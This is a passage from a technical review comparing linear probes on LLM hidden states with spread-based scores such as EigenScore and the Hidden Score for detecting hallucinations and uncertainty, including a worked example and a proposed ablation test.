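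Some of these figures overstate how well the probes work. On BioASQ, the probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even in early layers, and Kossen and colleagues think it had learned to recognise yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers. But semantic entropy was easier to predict from hidden states than correctness was. On new tasks, probes trained on semantic entropy also detected errors better than probes trained on correctness, by an average of 7.7 points for Llama-2-7B.

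In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) found one direction in an observer model's hidden states that separates text supported by a document from unsupported text. Moving a model's hidden states along that direction while it wrote changed how often it hallucinated, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* tests linear probes and EigenScore, a measure of spread, on benchmarks that supply a right and a wrong answer to each prompt. On three compressed models and four datasets, the probes reached AUROCs of 90.4 to 100, while EigenScore stayed between 43.3 and 52.9. EigenScore samples new answers without using either supplied one, so apart from sampling noise it gives both the same score and has to end up near 50. The paper attributes the failure to this protocol, which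 means the gap doesn't show that a direction works better than spread. The probes may also benefit from how the wrong answers were written. On HaluEval, where GPT-style models wrote them, a measure of attention at the first block alone reached 94.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and differences in style could account for some of that.

A more useful part of the study compares the average hidden states of right and wrong answers by dividing the distance between the two averages by the spread within each group. This ratio rises through the early layers and levels off in the second half of the network. Here the information is in the distance between the averages, and spread is noise that makes the groups harder to separate.

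A small example shows why information along one direction need not increase volume. Suppose a text has two tokens with hidden states (1, 0, a) and (0, 1, a), and the third coordinate, a, records how doubtful the model is. The determinant of their Gram matrix is 1 + 2a², so the Hidden Score is ½ log(1 + 2a²). The model might record doubt in any of these ways:

| How doubt is recorded | a when certain | a when doubtful | Hidden Score when certain | Hidden Score when doubtful |
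|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side of zero | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Doubt adds length | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Certainty adds length | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

A probe that reads the third coordinate separates the two states equally well in every row, because that coordinate always differs by 1. The Hidden Score can't separate them in the first row and ranks them in the wrong order in the third. The shorter vectors for unfamiliar subjects resemble the third row more than the second.

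The result in the first row holds for any number of tokens, and for the D-Score, matrix entropy and effective rank. Like a rotation, reversing the sign of one coordinate in every vector preserves all lengths and angles. If that coordinate encoded the model's certainty, reversing it could take the model from complete certainty to complete doubt without changing any of these scores.

EigenScore can detect doubt in another way. If a doubtful state at the end of the question leads the model to write different answers on different runs, those answers will have different vectors even though the doubt itself lies along one direction. This spread appears only after sampling. The token-based scores use a single text, so they can detect doubt only if it directly changes the shape of that text's hidden states.

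Even a successful probe may add little to simpler signals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the information available from a model's output into one strong detector. Adding hidden states to that detector raised AUROC by about 0.4 points on open-ended generation and 3.9 points on multiple-choice questions. The spread scores still need to be tested against a strong output-based detector in the same way.

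Researchers could also test directly whether a token-based score uses the direction that probes find. They would train a probe for semantic entropy, remove the component along the probe's direction from every token's vector, and recompute the Hidden Score. An unchanged AUROC would mean the score was responding to something else in the text. If the AUROC fell towards 50, the score was an indirect version of the probe, and the probe would probably predict uncertainty better.
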